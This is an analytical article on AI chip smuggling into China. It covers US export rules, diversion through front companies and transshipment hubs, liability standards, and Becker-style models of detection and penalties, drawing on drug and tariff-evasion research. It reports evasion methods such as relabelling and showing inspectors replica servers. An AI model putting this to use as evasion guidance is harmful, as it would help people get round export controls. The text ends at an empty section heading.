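# How price gaps, penalties and the risk of detection shape the smuggling of AI accelerators

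## Export controls on AI chips and the route to a forbidden buyer

AI chip smuggling is the covert movement of processors for artificial intelligence into countries to which the United States forbids their sale, above all China. It began after the US government first restricted these exports in October 2022, and has since become a large business. The offence is usually called diversion, which means sending a lawfully bought chip to a forbidden place or buyer. Epoch AI, a research institute, tallied allegations of diverted or missing chips amounting to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) People smuggle chips because the same machine sells for far more in China than in the United States, but they have to weigh that gain against the penalties and the chance of being caught.

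### The chips and the rules

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. That work consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which an accelerator speeds up by doing thousands of multiplications at once. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market. Its H100 came out in 2022, and the H200, B200 and B300 followed.

Few serious buyers want a single chip. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so manufacturers usually mount them eight at a time in a server, a metal chassis that also holds ordinary processors, memory, network cards, power supplies and cooling. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) gives the example of a Super Micro model that holds eight H100s. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars in the United States, and the newest generations cost the most.

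An export control is a rule that forbids selling a product to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. On 7 October 2022 it began to require a licence for sending China any chip that roughly matched Nvidia's 2020 A100 in both how fast it calculates and how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. That barred the A100 and the H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, and Chinese technology companies ordered about $5 billion worth of chips adapted for their market, according to Grunewald and Aird.

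BIS closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revised rule ignores the speed of data exchange and uses "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of roughly 15,800. The A100 scores about 5,000. The main threshold is 4,800, so the rule covers the A800 and H800 as well as the A100 and H100. BIS also set a lower band, which starts at 1,600 or 2,400 depending on the chip's performance density. According to Export Compliance Daily, the agency's reason was that chips just under the 2022 thresholds were still useful for training AI with military applications.

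The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to a long list of countries besides China. By default, BIS would refuse licences for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and approve them for most of the rest. Since November 2023 a seller has also needed a licence for any customer with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, even if the customer operates in Tokyo or Kuala Lumpur. Some exporters later doubted that this still applied, and BIS confirmed it in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

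Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not on the list of countries, so an exporter could ship to a company there without a licence if no Chinese firm owned it. The only exception was a worldwide rule of January 2025, which BIS chose not to enforce. BIS ended this licence-free trade on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need licences for those four countries and for Brazil, except where the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The smuggling cases of 2022 to 2026 therefore took place under the older, looser rules.

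Chinese companies can also get computing power lawfully. They can rent servers abroad, though the November rule requires a licence for data centres that provide them with the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. They can buy certain chips that BIS has been willing to license since January 2026, under conditions set out in a Federal Register (2026) notice.

The Financial Times reported in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* that receiving and selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China. The story described Chinese distributors supplying the B200 to data centres that serve Chinese AI companies. Sellers in China can therefore work fairly openly, with contracts and company filings, and the risk falls mostly on whoever gets the chips to them.

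### From Nvidia to the Chinese buyer

Nvidia designs the H100, and a contract manufacturer in Taiwan makes it. US rules still apply, because BIS claims jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Nvidia sells the chips on boards of eight to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. The builders assemble the servers and sell them either directly to large customers or to wholesale distributors.

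*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names only three major distributors: TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These distributors rarely deal with the firms that will run the machines. They sell to resellers, which are numerous worldwide and mostly small.

Up to this point, everybody has acted lawfully. The diversion starts with a pass-through company, which buys chips under its own name to forward them to a forbidden buyer. It poses as the final user or as the supplier of a local data centre. According to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*, shipments often cross several jurisdictions and front companies, with doctored export papers and false product labels. EconoTimes, in *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), also found companies that looked legitimate, transit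 points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods in five Justice Department prosecutions. Harithas, in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, divides the process into initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from a port and transshipment through other countries, and argues that analysts underrate smuggling because they look at single tactics rather than how smugglers combine them.

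C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or about $270,000 per shipment, roughly the price of a single server. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, about $30,000 a chip. They bought them from companies without the relevant credentials, as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS thinks its figures almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips named in the documents.

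Much larger flows are harder to interpret. Singapore accounted for nearly 18 per cent of Nvidia's sales by The Economist's count, though it has few data centres relative to its purchases. Some of those sales are probably legitimate, since a company can be invoiced in Singapore and have its servers delivered elsewhere. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and C4ADS reports that its ultimate owners may have Chinese ties. This doesn't prove that any of the chips reached China, but large imports and unclear ownership are about as much as an outsider can usually see.

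### Who is liable, and what they must have known

US export controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. Avellar and Grunewald quote the US government's phrase for this, "the law follows the goods". A trader in Malaysia who forwards an H100 to Shenzhen without a licence breaks US law even if he has never dealt with an American.

The penalty for an illegal export depends partly on what the exporter knew. Part 764 of BIS's regulations bans transactions that break the export rules, regardless of intent or knowledge, so a company that ships a server to China without a required licence has committed a violation even if it misread the rules. A separate clause bars anyone from buying, storing, selling, transporting, financing or forwarding an item while knowing that somebody has broken the rules with it or is about to. For either offence, BIS can impose civil fines and bar the offender from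 exporting. Only a wilful violation can lead to prison, with a maximum sentence of 20 years and a fine of up to $1 million.

When an H100 is diverted to China, Nvidia and the server builder are not responsible for what a distributor or reseller does with the chip unless they know that the buyer intends to divert it. The same rule applies to the distributor and the reseller for what happens after their own sale. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that in October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million. Freight forwarders and banks are liable if they knowingly move or finance the goods. The pass-through company faces the greatest legal risk because it knowingly exports without a licence. It has usually also lied to its supplier about the final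 user, which is a separate violation when the lie serves to get an export through.

The pass-through company is also often the hardest to reach. BIS can fine a foreign firm on its own authority, but an arrest requires a Justice Department indictment and then extradition. Avellar and Grunewald add that tracing a chip once a foreign company owns it may be impractical without formal cooperation from that company's country, because investigators would need company records and perhaps inspections there. The Chinese buyer also breaks US law if he knows about the violation when he buys, but he breaks no Chinese law. The US can therefore only use measures such as the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom sales need a licence, and being listed has little effect on a buyer who already relies on smugglers.

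Most of the liability in the lawful part of the supply chain therefore depends on "knowledge", which BIS defines more broadly than everyday usage does. It covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true. Officials may infer such awareness when a seller consciously disregards facts it knows or wilfully avoids learning others. A seller who notices a warning sign, or "red flag", has a duty to inquire and may not "self-blind" by deliberately avoiding inconvenient facts.

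*Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) lists warning signs specific to AI chips. They include a customer that had never received such chips before October 2022, a home address on an order too big for personal use, an unknown installation address, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and floor space for the machines. BIS recommends that sellers look up when the customer was founded and who owns it, and get a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what. It also recommends, as a voluntary best practice, that the supplier or an independent auditor visit the data centre.

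This knowledge standard catches careless and complicit sellers, but it does much less about a seller who asks the proper questions and gets plausible answers from a well-prepared front company. Each additional reseller also puts another firm between Nvidia and any information that would count as knowledge. Sellers profit from every server they ship, and the law gives them little reason to investigate beyond the duty to follow up red flags.

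### What helps the smuggler and what gets in the way

AI chips are valuable for their weight. A server worth several hundred thousand dollars weighs roughly 100 kilograms, so even air freight adds very little to its price. Unlike heroin, the chips are also legal to trade in most of the world, and a pallet of Nvidia servers in a Malaysian warehouse looks the same whether it is going to a local data centre or to Shenzhen. Because so few companies make comparable chips, Chinese buyers who cannot get them through Nvidia's lawful channels will pay a premium to whoever can supply them. The small number of suppliers also helps the government, since nearly every chip passes through a handful of large firms at the start, but control becomes difficult once the chips reach resellers.

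Grunewald and Aird estimated in 2023 that if many shell companies each placed small orders with distributors, smuggling costs would leave Chinese buyers with 20 per cent less computing power per dollar than other customers. If a few genuine cloud companies served as fronts and bought in bulk, the loss would be only 3 per cent, although bulk buyers face stricter vetting. Both estimates are rough, with very wide ranges (0.4 to 96 per cent for the first), and they assume smugglers charge only enough to break even. They still suggest that moving the chips is cheap. If so, when smuggled chips sell for several times the normal price, most of the markup must come from something else, such as scarcity, risk and the smuggler's profit.

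Their forecast of volume was less accurate. They expected that a determined effort could get roughly 5,500 advanced chips into China in 2025, with a range of 150 to 200,000. The actual number seems to have been near or above the top of that range, though Epoch AI's tally is not strictly comparable because it counts allegations, covers more than one year and uses a different unit.

Servers also have drawbacks for a smuggler. They are too bulky to hide in a suitcase. An eight-chip H100 server draws around 10 kilowatts, so a front company that claims to run hundreds of them needs a building with enough electricity and cooling, which an inspector can check.

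Servers and chips also carry serial numbers, which in principle let an inspector confirm that the machines in the racks are the ones the exporter shipped. Avellar and Grunewald note that the inspector needs a record of what should be there. BIS holds export filings, but these cover past shipments, not what a site holds today, and its general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs. Labels can also mislead. Prosecutors in the 2026 Super Micro case allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to test whether the equipment runs.

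Nvidia does not service or support diverted machines, so buyers in China have to find spare parts and engineers elsewhere and bear the loss when a chip fails. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026), an article on the Super Micro charges, quotes a statement that unlawful diversion is "a losing proposition". Chinese buyers have nevertheless kept paying well above the US price for servers without a warranty, so computing power must matter more to them than support.

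## The smuggler's calculation

Economists usually analyse the smuggler's trade-off between profit and risk with a model from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay that Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and money in some other way. Criminals in this model have the same basic motives as everybody else but stand to gain and lose different amounts. Other theories of the time explained crime by factors ranging from skull type to family upbringing.

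### The break-even chance of getting caught

In Becker's model an offence brings the offender an income of Y. With probability p the state convicts him, and he then bears a punishment worth f in money. His expected utility, meaning his average satisfaction across the two outcomes, is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U(x) is the satisfaction he gets from x dollars. The simplest case is a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about how much money he ends up with on average. For him the expression reduces to Y − pf, so the offence pays as long as p is below Y / f.

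To apply this to AI chips, suppose a smuggler buys a server for P0 where it is legal and sells it for Pc in China. He spends c on the route, which covers freight, false papers, the front company and his own time. F is the money value of the penalty per server. With later detection, investigators discover the scheme only after he has delivered the server and collected his money. His income from the offence is then Pc − P0 − c, his punishment is F alone, and the break-even detection probability, at which smuggling stops paying, is

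p* = (Pc − P0 − c) / F

With interception, the authorities stop the server before delivery and he never gets paid. He has already spent P0 and c, and he owes F as well. Compared with a successful run, he is worse off by the whole sale price plus the penalty. So f becomes Pc + F, and

p* = (Pc − P0 − c) / (Pc + F)

Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $500,000, sells them for $1 million, spends $50,000 on the route and faces a $1 million fine if caught. He makes $450,000 on a successful run. On average, he breaks even if the chance of interception on the way is 22.5 per cent, or if the chance of detection after the buyer has paid is 45 per cent. Inspectors on the route therefore need to catch only half as many shipments as later investigators to make smuggling unprofitable.

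Other prices and fines move the thresholds a good deal. The table keeps the purchase price at $500,000 and the route at $50,000.

| Sale price in China | Penalty per server | Break-even with interception | Break-even with later detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | none | 45% | no deterrence |
| $1 million | $400,000 | 32% | no deterrence |
| $1 million | $1 million | 22.5% | 45% |
| $1 million | $2 million | 15% | 22.5% |
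| $2 million | $1 million | 48% | no deterrence |
| $2 million | $5 million | 21% | 29% |

"No deterrence" means that the penalty is smaller than the profit, so a smuggler who knew that investigators would find him later would still make money. Interception always has some deterrent effect, because he loses the server even if the fine is zero.

The required penalty becomes very large when detection is rare. If the authorities intercept one shipment in twenty, the smuggler completes 19 deliveries on average before losing one, and earns $8.55 million from them. He loses the $550,000 he spent on the failed shipment. To wipe out the rest of his gain, the penalty has to be $8 million, or sixteen times the price of the server.

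F also has to include prison. Becker converted a sentence into money by adding the earnings a prisoner loses to the value he places on his freedom, discounting later years. A trader who puts that total at $500,000 a year would treat five years in prison as a loss of about $2.5 million, ignoring the discount. If he thinks he has a 20 per cent chance of serving them, the expected cost is $500,000. The profit on two servers covers that, and he could move a hundred. A prison term can't keep growing in proportion to the number of servers, so it deters a large operation much less, per server, than a small one. Seizure doesn't have this weakness, because the smuggler's loss grows with the number of servers intercepted.

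### When a likelier penalty deters more than a harsher one

When detected shipments are intercepted, raising the chance of detection deters more than raising the penalty by the same percentage, even for a risk-neutral smuggler. At the break-even point in the main example, his expected loss is 22.5 per cent of $2 million, or $450,000. Raising the chance of detection by a tenth increases that loss to $495,000. Raising the fine by a tenth increases it only to $472,500, because half of the $2 million is the lost sale price, which the fine doesn't affect.

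When detection comes later, a risk-neutral smuggler cares only about the chance of a fine, p, multiplied by its size, F, while other smugglers also care how that product is split between the two. A 45 per cent chance of a $1 million fine and a 10 per cent chance of a $4.5 million fine both cost $450,000 on average. A smuggler who dislikes risk fears the larger, rarer fine more, while one who likes risk prefers it because he has a 90 per cent chance of paying nothing. Becker showed that making punishment more likely deters more than making it proportionately harsher only for people who like risk. Experienced judges believed that certainty mattered more, and early estimates for seven types of American felony mostly supported this view, so Becker inferred that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face.

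Becker also explained why governments are tempted to rely on severe punishment. Catching more offenders takes more police, judges and juries. A government can spend less by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more heavily, which can leave the expected punishment unchanged. If offenders were neutral or averse to risk, the cheapest policy would be a very small chance of a very heavy punishment. Durlauf and Nagin study the same trade-off by holding the product of arrest probability and sentence length constant and comparing the costs of police and prisons.

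One reason that policy works badly against smugglers, regardless of their taste for risk, is that penalties are delayed. If a smuggler discounts the future at 15 per cent a year, a $1 million fine five years after the sale counts for only about $500,000, and the break-even chance of later detection rises from 45 to about 90 per cent. Lengthening a sentence also has a limited effect because the extra years come at the end. At the same discount rate, doubling a sentence from ten years to twenty adds only about 25 per cent to its weight in the smuggler's calculation. Interception avoids this problem because the smuggler loses the server at once.

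Many smugglers are also beyond the reach of penalties. Lawyers call an offender "judgment proof" if he can't pay what a court orders. A front company with $50,000 in the bank can lose at most $50,000, whatever fine the statute allows. If its owner can avoid arrest, his interception threshold in the main example is 43 per cent and the risk of later detection doesn't deter him, however high the maximum fine.

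Punishing a smuggler who is abroad takes more steps after discovery. Suppose investigators discover 40 per cent of schemes, prosecutors charge the smugglers in half of those, and police arrest a quarter of the people charged. Only 5 per cent of smugglers then face a court. Doubling any one of the three rates doubles that figure. If police arrest few of the people charged, better investigation alone still leaves most of the smugglers it identifies unpunished.

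### What studies of crime have found

Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in *Deterrence* (2013), a survey for economists, that more police presence consistently deters crime, while lengthening already long sentences has a modest effect at most. Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed about twenty years of economic research in *Criminal Deterrence* and called the evidence for deterrence mixed overall. They found that crime responds to policing and to the availability of attractive legal jobs, but that there is far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. The finding about jobs fits Becker's model, in which a better legal income makes offending less attractive. Similarly, a chip trader with a profitable lawful business has more reason to stay out of smuggling than one without.

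In a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, for a series on criminal justice reform, Nagin picked out five studies of imprisonment that he found convincing. The strongest effect came from a randomised trial in which the imminent threat of jail, even for a short stay, made many people pay the court fines they owed. In California, offenders with two "strikes" who faced 25 years or more for a third had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than comparable offenders with one strike. Those sentences probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented would have. Tougher federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicide. Neither of the other two studies found a convincing drop in offending when young people reached the age at which adult courts take over and penalties jump.

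Nagin concluded that short sentences deter crime when offenders expect to serve them, but that adding years to a long sentence has little or no effect. The maximum sentence for a wilful export violation is already 20 years, so on this evidence raising it would deter very little additional smuggling.

The evidence on policing is better, but most of it concerns street crime. One experiment roughly doubled police patrols at high-crime spots in Minneapolis, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Crime also fell in the centre of Washington, DC, when terrorism alerts brought more officers there. The closest parallel to smuggling comes from Denmark, where German occupiers arrested the entire police force in September 1944. Robberies immediately rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Diversion is more like fraud than robbery, because it consists largely of lying on documents,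 which a visible officer does little to stop.

Nagin also distinguishes between police as "sentinels", whose presence prevents crime, and police as "apprehension agents", who catch offenders afterwards. He thinks most of policing's deterrent effect comes from sentinels, and finds little strong evidence that catching people after the fact deters others. For chips, a sentinel would be something like an inspector who visits a data centre before the exporter ships to it, while a prosecution two years later would be apprehension. Nagin's evidence therefore favours checks before delivery, as the formulas do, though none of these studies measured the effect of either kind of enforcement on export fraud.

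Harsher penalties do sometimes seem to deter crime. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, examined research on an Italian pardon that released prisoners early on condition that anyone who reoffended would serve the rest of their old sentence as well as any new one. Each 10 per cent increase in the sentence a person would face was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer convictions. However, people with more unserved time had also spent less time in Italy's overcrowded prisons, which may themselves make people more likely to offend, and the study can't fully separate this effect from deterrence. Even if deterrence explains the whole result, the Italian police could find these people and return them to prison, and police often can't do this with a smuggler abroad.

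### How enforcement changes the price and the quantity

So far the price in China has been a given. In a competitive market it depends partly on the risk, because smugglers keep entering the trade until the expected profit is gone. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, worked this out for drugs. They assumed that the police confiscate the goods when they catch a trafficker and fine him on top. In the notation used here, the price settles at

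Pc = (P0 + c + pF) / (1 − p)

The interception formula can also be solved for the selling price. With the purchase price, route cost and fine from the main example, a 10 per cent chance of interception gives a price of about $722,000. The price is $1 million at 22.5 per cent, about $1.2 million at 30 per cent and $2.1 million at 50 per cent. It rises at an increasing rate because fewer successful deliveries have to cover the cost of more seized servers.

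A wide price gap tempts people to smuggle, but it may also exist because enforcement has made smuggling expensive. If the gap only compensates smugglers for their risk, a bigger gap doesn't attract more of them, but those who aren't caught make more money. At a 30 per cent risk, a successful run in this example earns about $664,000 instead of $450,000.

The price gap can also come from scarcity. If smugglers can obtain only a limited number of servers, the price rises to whatever the keenest buyers will pay, regardless of the smugglers' risk. Tougher enforcement then mostly reduces the smugglers' profits. Becker and colleagues explain that a given enforcement cost has less effect on price and quantity when supply is less elastic. They add that police should concentrate on marginal suppliers, who tend to be smaller, younger and financially weaker. Raising those suppliers' costs raises the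 market price, whereas a large, efficient supplier can absorb the cost and keep selling. This assumes that enforcement works like a tax on each unit. If an arrest shuts down a large smuggler completely and nobody can replace his supply, targeting large smugglers may be the better choice.

The effect of a higher price on smuggling depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1 per cent. Becker and colleagues say that there are no reliable estimates for illegal drugs, but that the available ones cluster around −0.5. If the elasticity stays at −0.5 as the price changes, enforcement that doubles the price multiplies the quantity bought by 2 to the power −0.5, or about 0.71. Buyers take 29 per cent less but pay twice as much per unit, so smugglers' revenue rises by 41 per cent.

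For servers, that would mean the market shrinks from 100 machines at $1 million each to 71 at $2 million each, while spending grows from $100 million to $141 million. Fewer machines would arrive, but there would be more money in the trade for better routes, false papers and bribes. Becker and colleagues stress that when demand is inelastic (an elasticity between 0 and −1), tougher enforcement draws more resources into supplying the illegal good.

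The outcome changes if buyers are more sensitive to price. At an elasticity of −1, the same doubling in price halves the quantity and leaves revenue unchanged. At −1.5, it cuts the quantity by 65 per cent and revenue by 29 per cent. Demand for AI chips could plausibly be more elastic than demand for heroin, since a company can rent servers abroad or buy permitted chips instead. A government that withdraws these legal alternatives makes buyers less sensitive to the smugglers' price, so decisions about them are part of enforcement policy.

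Becker and colleagues used the same reasoning to compare a ban with a tax. A ban raises the price by wasting resources, as suppliers hide their trade, lose goods and go to prison, while a tax raises it by transferring money to the government. Suppose enforcement is tough enough that a smuggler needs $1 million to cover his costs on a server that a lawful seller can supply for $500,000. If the government legalised the sale and taxed it at $490,000, lawful sellers could charge $990,000 and undercut the smugglers. Buyers would get almost the same number of servers as under the ban, and the government would collect $490,000 on each. It would still need to be ready to punish untaxed sales, but there would be few of them.

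The argument depends on the government wanting fewer sales rather than none. If every additional unit does more harm than good, and enforcement costs nothing, the optimal legal quantity in the model is zero. Export controls on AI chips may fit this case, if the government fears what any buyer in China would do with the chips. A tax would let any buyer who could pay obtain them, including the military buyers the government most wants to exclude. A licence with a fee, for chips or customers the government considers tolerable, would be a closer equivalent.

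Their broader conclusion about prohibition is also hard to apply to AI accelerators. They calculate that, with an elasticity of −0.5, a war on drugs is worthwhile only if the harm of drug use to others is more than twice its value to the users. This counts the users' enjoyment as a benefit to society. The US government has little reason to count a Chinese company's benefit from a smuggled server, so it could sensibly enforce a ban that would fail their test.

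### The drug war as a test

Illegal drugs offer the longest test of whether enforcement raises prices. In *Risks and Prices* (1986), Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued that enforcement raises them almost as a tax would, because dealers charge for the risks they take, as miners and deep-sea divers do. But they expected extra risk for importers and high-level distributors to have only a modest effect on street prices.

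Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, returned to the theory 25 years later. If the police regularly seize a third of all drugs, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, and users pay for the difference. They attributed 24 per cent of the US retail price of cocaine in 1990 to compensation for the risk of prison, 33 per cent to the risk of violence, and 8 to 11 per cent to seizures of drugs and assets. The wholesale price in Colombia accounted for 1 per cent. A courier company would have carried a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for under $50, but smuggling a kilogram of cocaine added about $13,500.

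This strongly supports the idea that prohibition makes drugs expensive, but the effect of tougher enforcement is much less clear. A US cocaine seller's risk of prison was probably more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet the price of cocaine had fallen by about three quarters. Falling demand doesn't seem to explain this. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that markets can spend long periods out of equilibrium, and that the cocaine industry's growth may have lowered costs at every level. They conclude that a modest level of enforcement may bring most of the benefits of a ban. Enforcement also seems better at preventing a mass market than at shrinking one.

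*Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) reviewed the research and found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises drug prices, even at the level of the trade that police target, let alone on the street. But the studies were few and had serious problems, and the review calls them a basis for agnosticism rather than proof that enforcement fails. *Une preuve de plus sur l’inefficacité des interventions de réduction de l’offre* (2014), a comment on the review from IDPC, a network of drug-policy groups, says that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of enforcement because they lack systematic price data and have few cases in which enforcement changed for reasons unrelated to the market.

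Drugs such as cocaine and heroin gain most of their price after they cross the border, but a smuggled AI server already has most of its final price by then. Caulkins and Reuter use the example of heroin that sells for $50,000 a kilogram at the US border and $500,000 on the street. Suppose better interdiction raises the border price by half. In one theory, dealers pass on only the extra $25,000, which adds 5 per cent to the street price. In another, dealers' costs rise in proportion to the value of what they handle, so the street price also goes up by half. The historical data don't settle which theory is right. The dispute matters less for servers, because they pass through few hands once they reach China and little is added to their price. Under either theory, interception at the border should raise the final price of a server by a much larger percentage than the first theory predicts for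 heroin. This weakens the case for applying to chips the finding, restated by Aziani (2026), that even large increases in drug seizures barely affect the markets where people consume the drugs.

Chips are also harder to replace at the source than drugs. When a government destroys coca fields, farmers elsewhere plant more, but smugglers can't turn to a new producer for H100s. Shell companies and freight forwarders, however, are as easy to replace as street dealers, and investigators encounter these intermediaries most often.

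Timing could also matter. Pollack and Reuter think enforcement may work best against new markets, when buyers and sellers are still trying to find each other, though they admit this is hard to study because a market that never forms leaves no data. Chip smuggling is only a few years old, but its buyers and sellers have already found each other.

### Objections to the rational smuggler

Critics of Becker's approach often say that real offenders don't calculate. Becker replied that the theory doesn't require perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". It requires only that people tend to offend less when the expected punishment rises, which can be true on average even if some offenders ignore punishment entirely. The objection has some merit for teenagers. One study that Nagin reviewed found that young men expected a higher risk of jail after they reached adulthood, but found no convincing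 change in their behavior. The objection is weaker for smugglers of AI servers, who have to raise hundreds of thousands of dollars per machine, compare quotes and pay forwarders, and who probably also consider the risk of losing the goods.

A stronger objection is that people act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2025) concludes that estimates of risk often, though not always, shape rule-breaking, with the likelihood of punishment mattering most, its speed next and its severity least. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*, a US government bulletin based on Nagin's work, warns that even draconian punishment won't deter criminals who see only a slim chance of getting caught. The model can account for this if p stands for the risk the smuggler perceives. But a government can then deter people by publicising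 cases as well as by bringing them, and better detection has no deterrent effect until smugglers hear about it.

Beliefs about small risks may be especially easy to change. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), which summarises Chalfin and McCrary's review, describes Durlauf and Nagin's argument that people overestimate the likelihood of rare events. When offenders think detection very unlikely, even a small rise in the perceived chance can therefore have a large effect. A few well-publicised seizures might then deter more smugglers than the formulas imply. The effect could also fade with experience, since a smuggler who has made ten deliveries without trouble has good reason to lower his estimate of the risk.

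The formulas also leave out shame, lost careers and broken business relationships. Nagin thinks these informal penalties may far exceed the legal ones, and that they depend more on getting caught than on the sentence. Including them in F makes F vary enormously from person to person. A sales executive at a server company could lose his job, reputation and professional future on the day of his arrest. The nominal director of a month-old shell company has none of these to lose. The same law and chance of detection may therefore deter the executive but not the director, which gives smugglers a reason to put the director's name on the paperwork.

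The theory has so many adjustable terms that researchers can make it explain anything by adjusting them after the fact. If smuggling continues despite heavy penalties, an economist can always say that smugglers enjoy risk, discount the future or underestimate the danger. But the theory also makes predictions that can fail, such as that the price of an illegal good should rise when the risk of supplying it does. Cocaine prices fell for two decades as that risk rose, and economists have had to look beyond the simple version of the theory to explain why.

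## Tariff evasion in China and the Philippines

If smugglers weigh profit against risk, they should smuggle more when the price gap widens and less when inspections become more likely. Smugglers don't report what they move, so both predictions are hard to test. Tariff evasion is easier to measure, because goods that cross a border usually appear in the records of two governments, and the trader has a reason to deceive only the one that collects the duty. The duty also acts as a price gap of known size, since an importer who evades a 40 per cent duty keeps money that honest competitors have to pay.

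### Missing imports

In 1998 China charged a tariff and a value-added tax on imports that together averaged 36 per cent. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, asked how much more importers evaded when the rate was higher. For each product, they compared the value that Hong Kong reported exporting to China with the value that China reported importing from Hong Kong. The Chinese importer owed tax on whatever he declared, so he gained by declaring less. The Hong Kong exporter didn't owe the tax and had no such reason to lie. Without evasion or recording errors, the two figures should match, so Fisman and Wei defined the evasion gap as

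gap = log(exports reported by Hong Kong) − log(imports reported by China)

If Hong Kong reports $10 million of a product and China records $7.4 million, the gap is about 0.3.

They chose 1998 because China kept a single tariff schedule all year. Their products were the six-digit categories of the Harmonized System, the international code for traded goods, which is fine enough to separate computer-controlled milling machines from ordinary ones. They dropped products with missing records, mixed tax rates or almost no direct trade, which left 1,663. The tax on these ranged from 13 to 104 per cent. They then estimated

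gap = α + β × tax rate + error

and found a β of 2.93, with a standard error of 0.74. Each extra percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3 per cent wider. For two products whose rates differ by ten points, China would record about a quarter less of the higher-taxed one for every dollar that Hong Kong exported.

The tax rate explains only 2 per cent of the variation between products. Much of the rest is probably noise, because Chinese customs often mistakenly recorded goods from Taiwan and elsewhere as Hong Kong's own when they had only passed through Hong Kong. As a result, China recorded slightly more imports on average than Hong Kong recorded direct exports. Evasion would have the opposite effect, so the average gap can't be used to estimate how much evasion there was. The slope is more reliable, because goods from Taiwan were taxed at the same rate as goods from Hong Kong and importers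 had no tax reason to confuse the two. When Fisman and Wei averaged the gaps at each of the 42 tax rates to reduce the noise, the slope hardly changed and the rate explained 23 per cent of the variation.

They also looked at changes from 1997 to 1998, after China had cut the average rate by 5.6 points. The slope was 1.71 and only just statistically significant. Lasting differences between products may therefore account for part of the main estimate, although noisy data also tend to shrink estimates based on changes.

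Evasion hardly changed with the tax rate below about 34 per cent, rose steeply between 34 and 42 per cent, and rose more slowly above that. Fisman and Wei suggest that evasion may have a fixed cost, which would make it profitable only above a certain rate. Alternatively, the chance of detection may have stayed the same as the tax rose, so that the gain from evasion grew faster than the risk. The penalties do little to explain the pattern. Chinese law provided for confiscation and a fine of unspecified size, and courts had sentenced some importers and customs officials to death.

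Importers had little reason to evade tariffs they could lawfully avoid. On average, 80 per cent of a product's imports by value entered free of tariffs, for instance under special schemes. A higher official rate had no effect on the gap for fully exempt products. For products with no exemptions, the implied slope was about 16, but few products came close to that case, and the estimate drops by a third without the most extreme gaps.

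Later work with better records supports the method but shows how crude it is. *Containing Tariff Evasion* (Anne, Chalendard and colleagues, 2023) matched French export declarations with Madagascan import declarations for the same shipping containers between 2014 and 2016. In more than two-fifths of the containers, importers misreported in ways that raised their own tariff bills, which looks like error rather than fraud. Discrepancies still increased with the tariff, and Madagascar's tariff revenue would have been 24 per cent higher if importers had reported what the French exporters did. Five importers accounted for three-quarters of the loss, and none of the top evaders was among the country's largest importers. Madagascan customs officers recovered only 1.8 per cent of the losses by correcting declared values.

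### False labels, uncertain prices and a stop in Hong Kong

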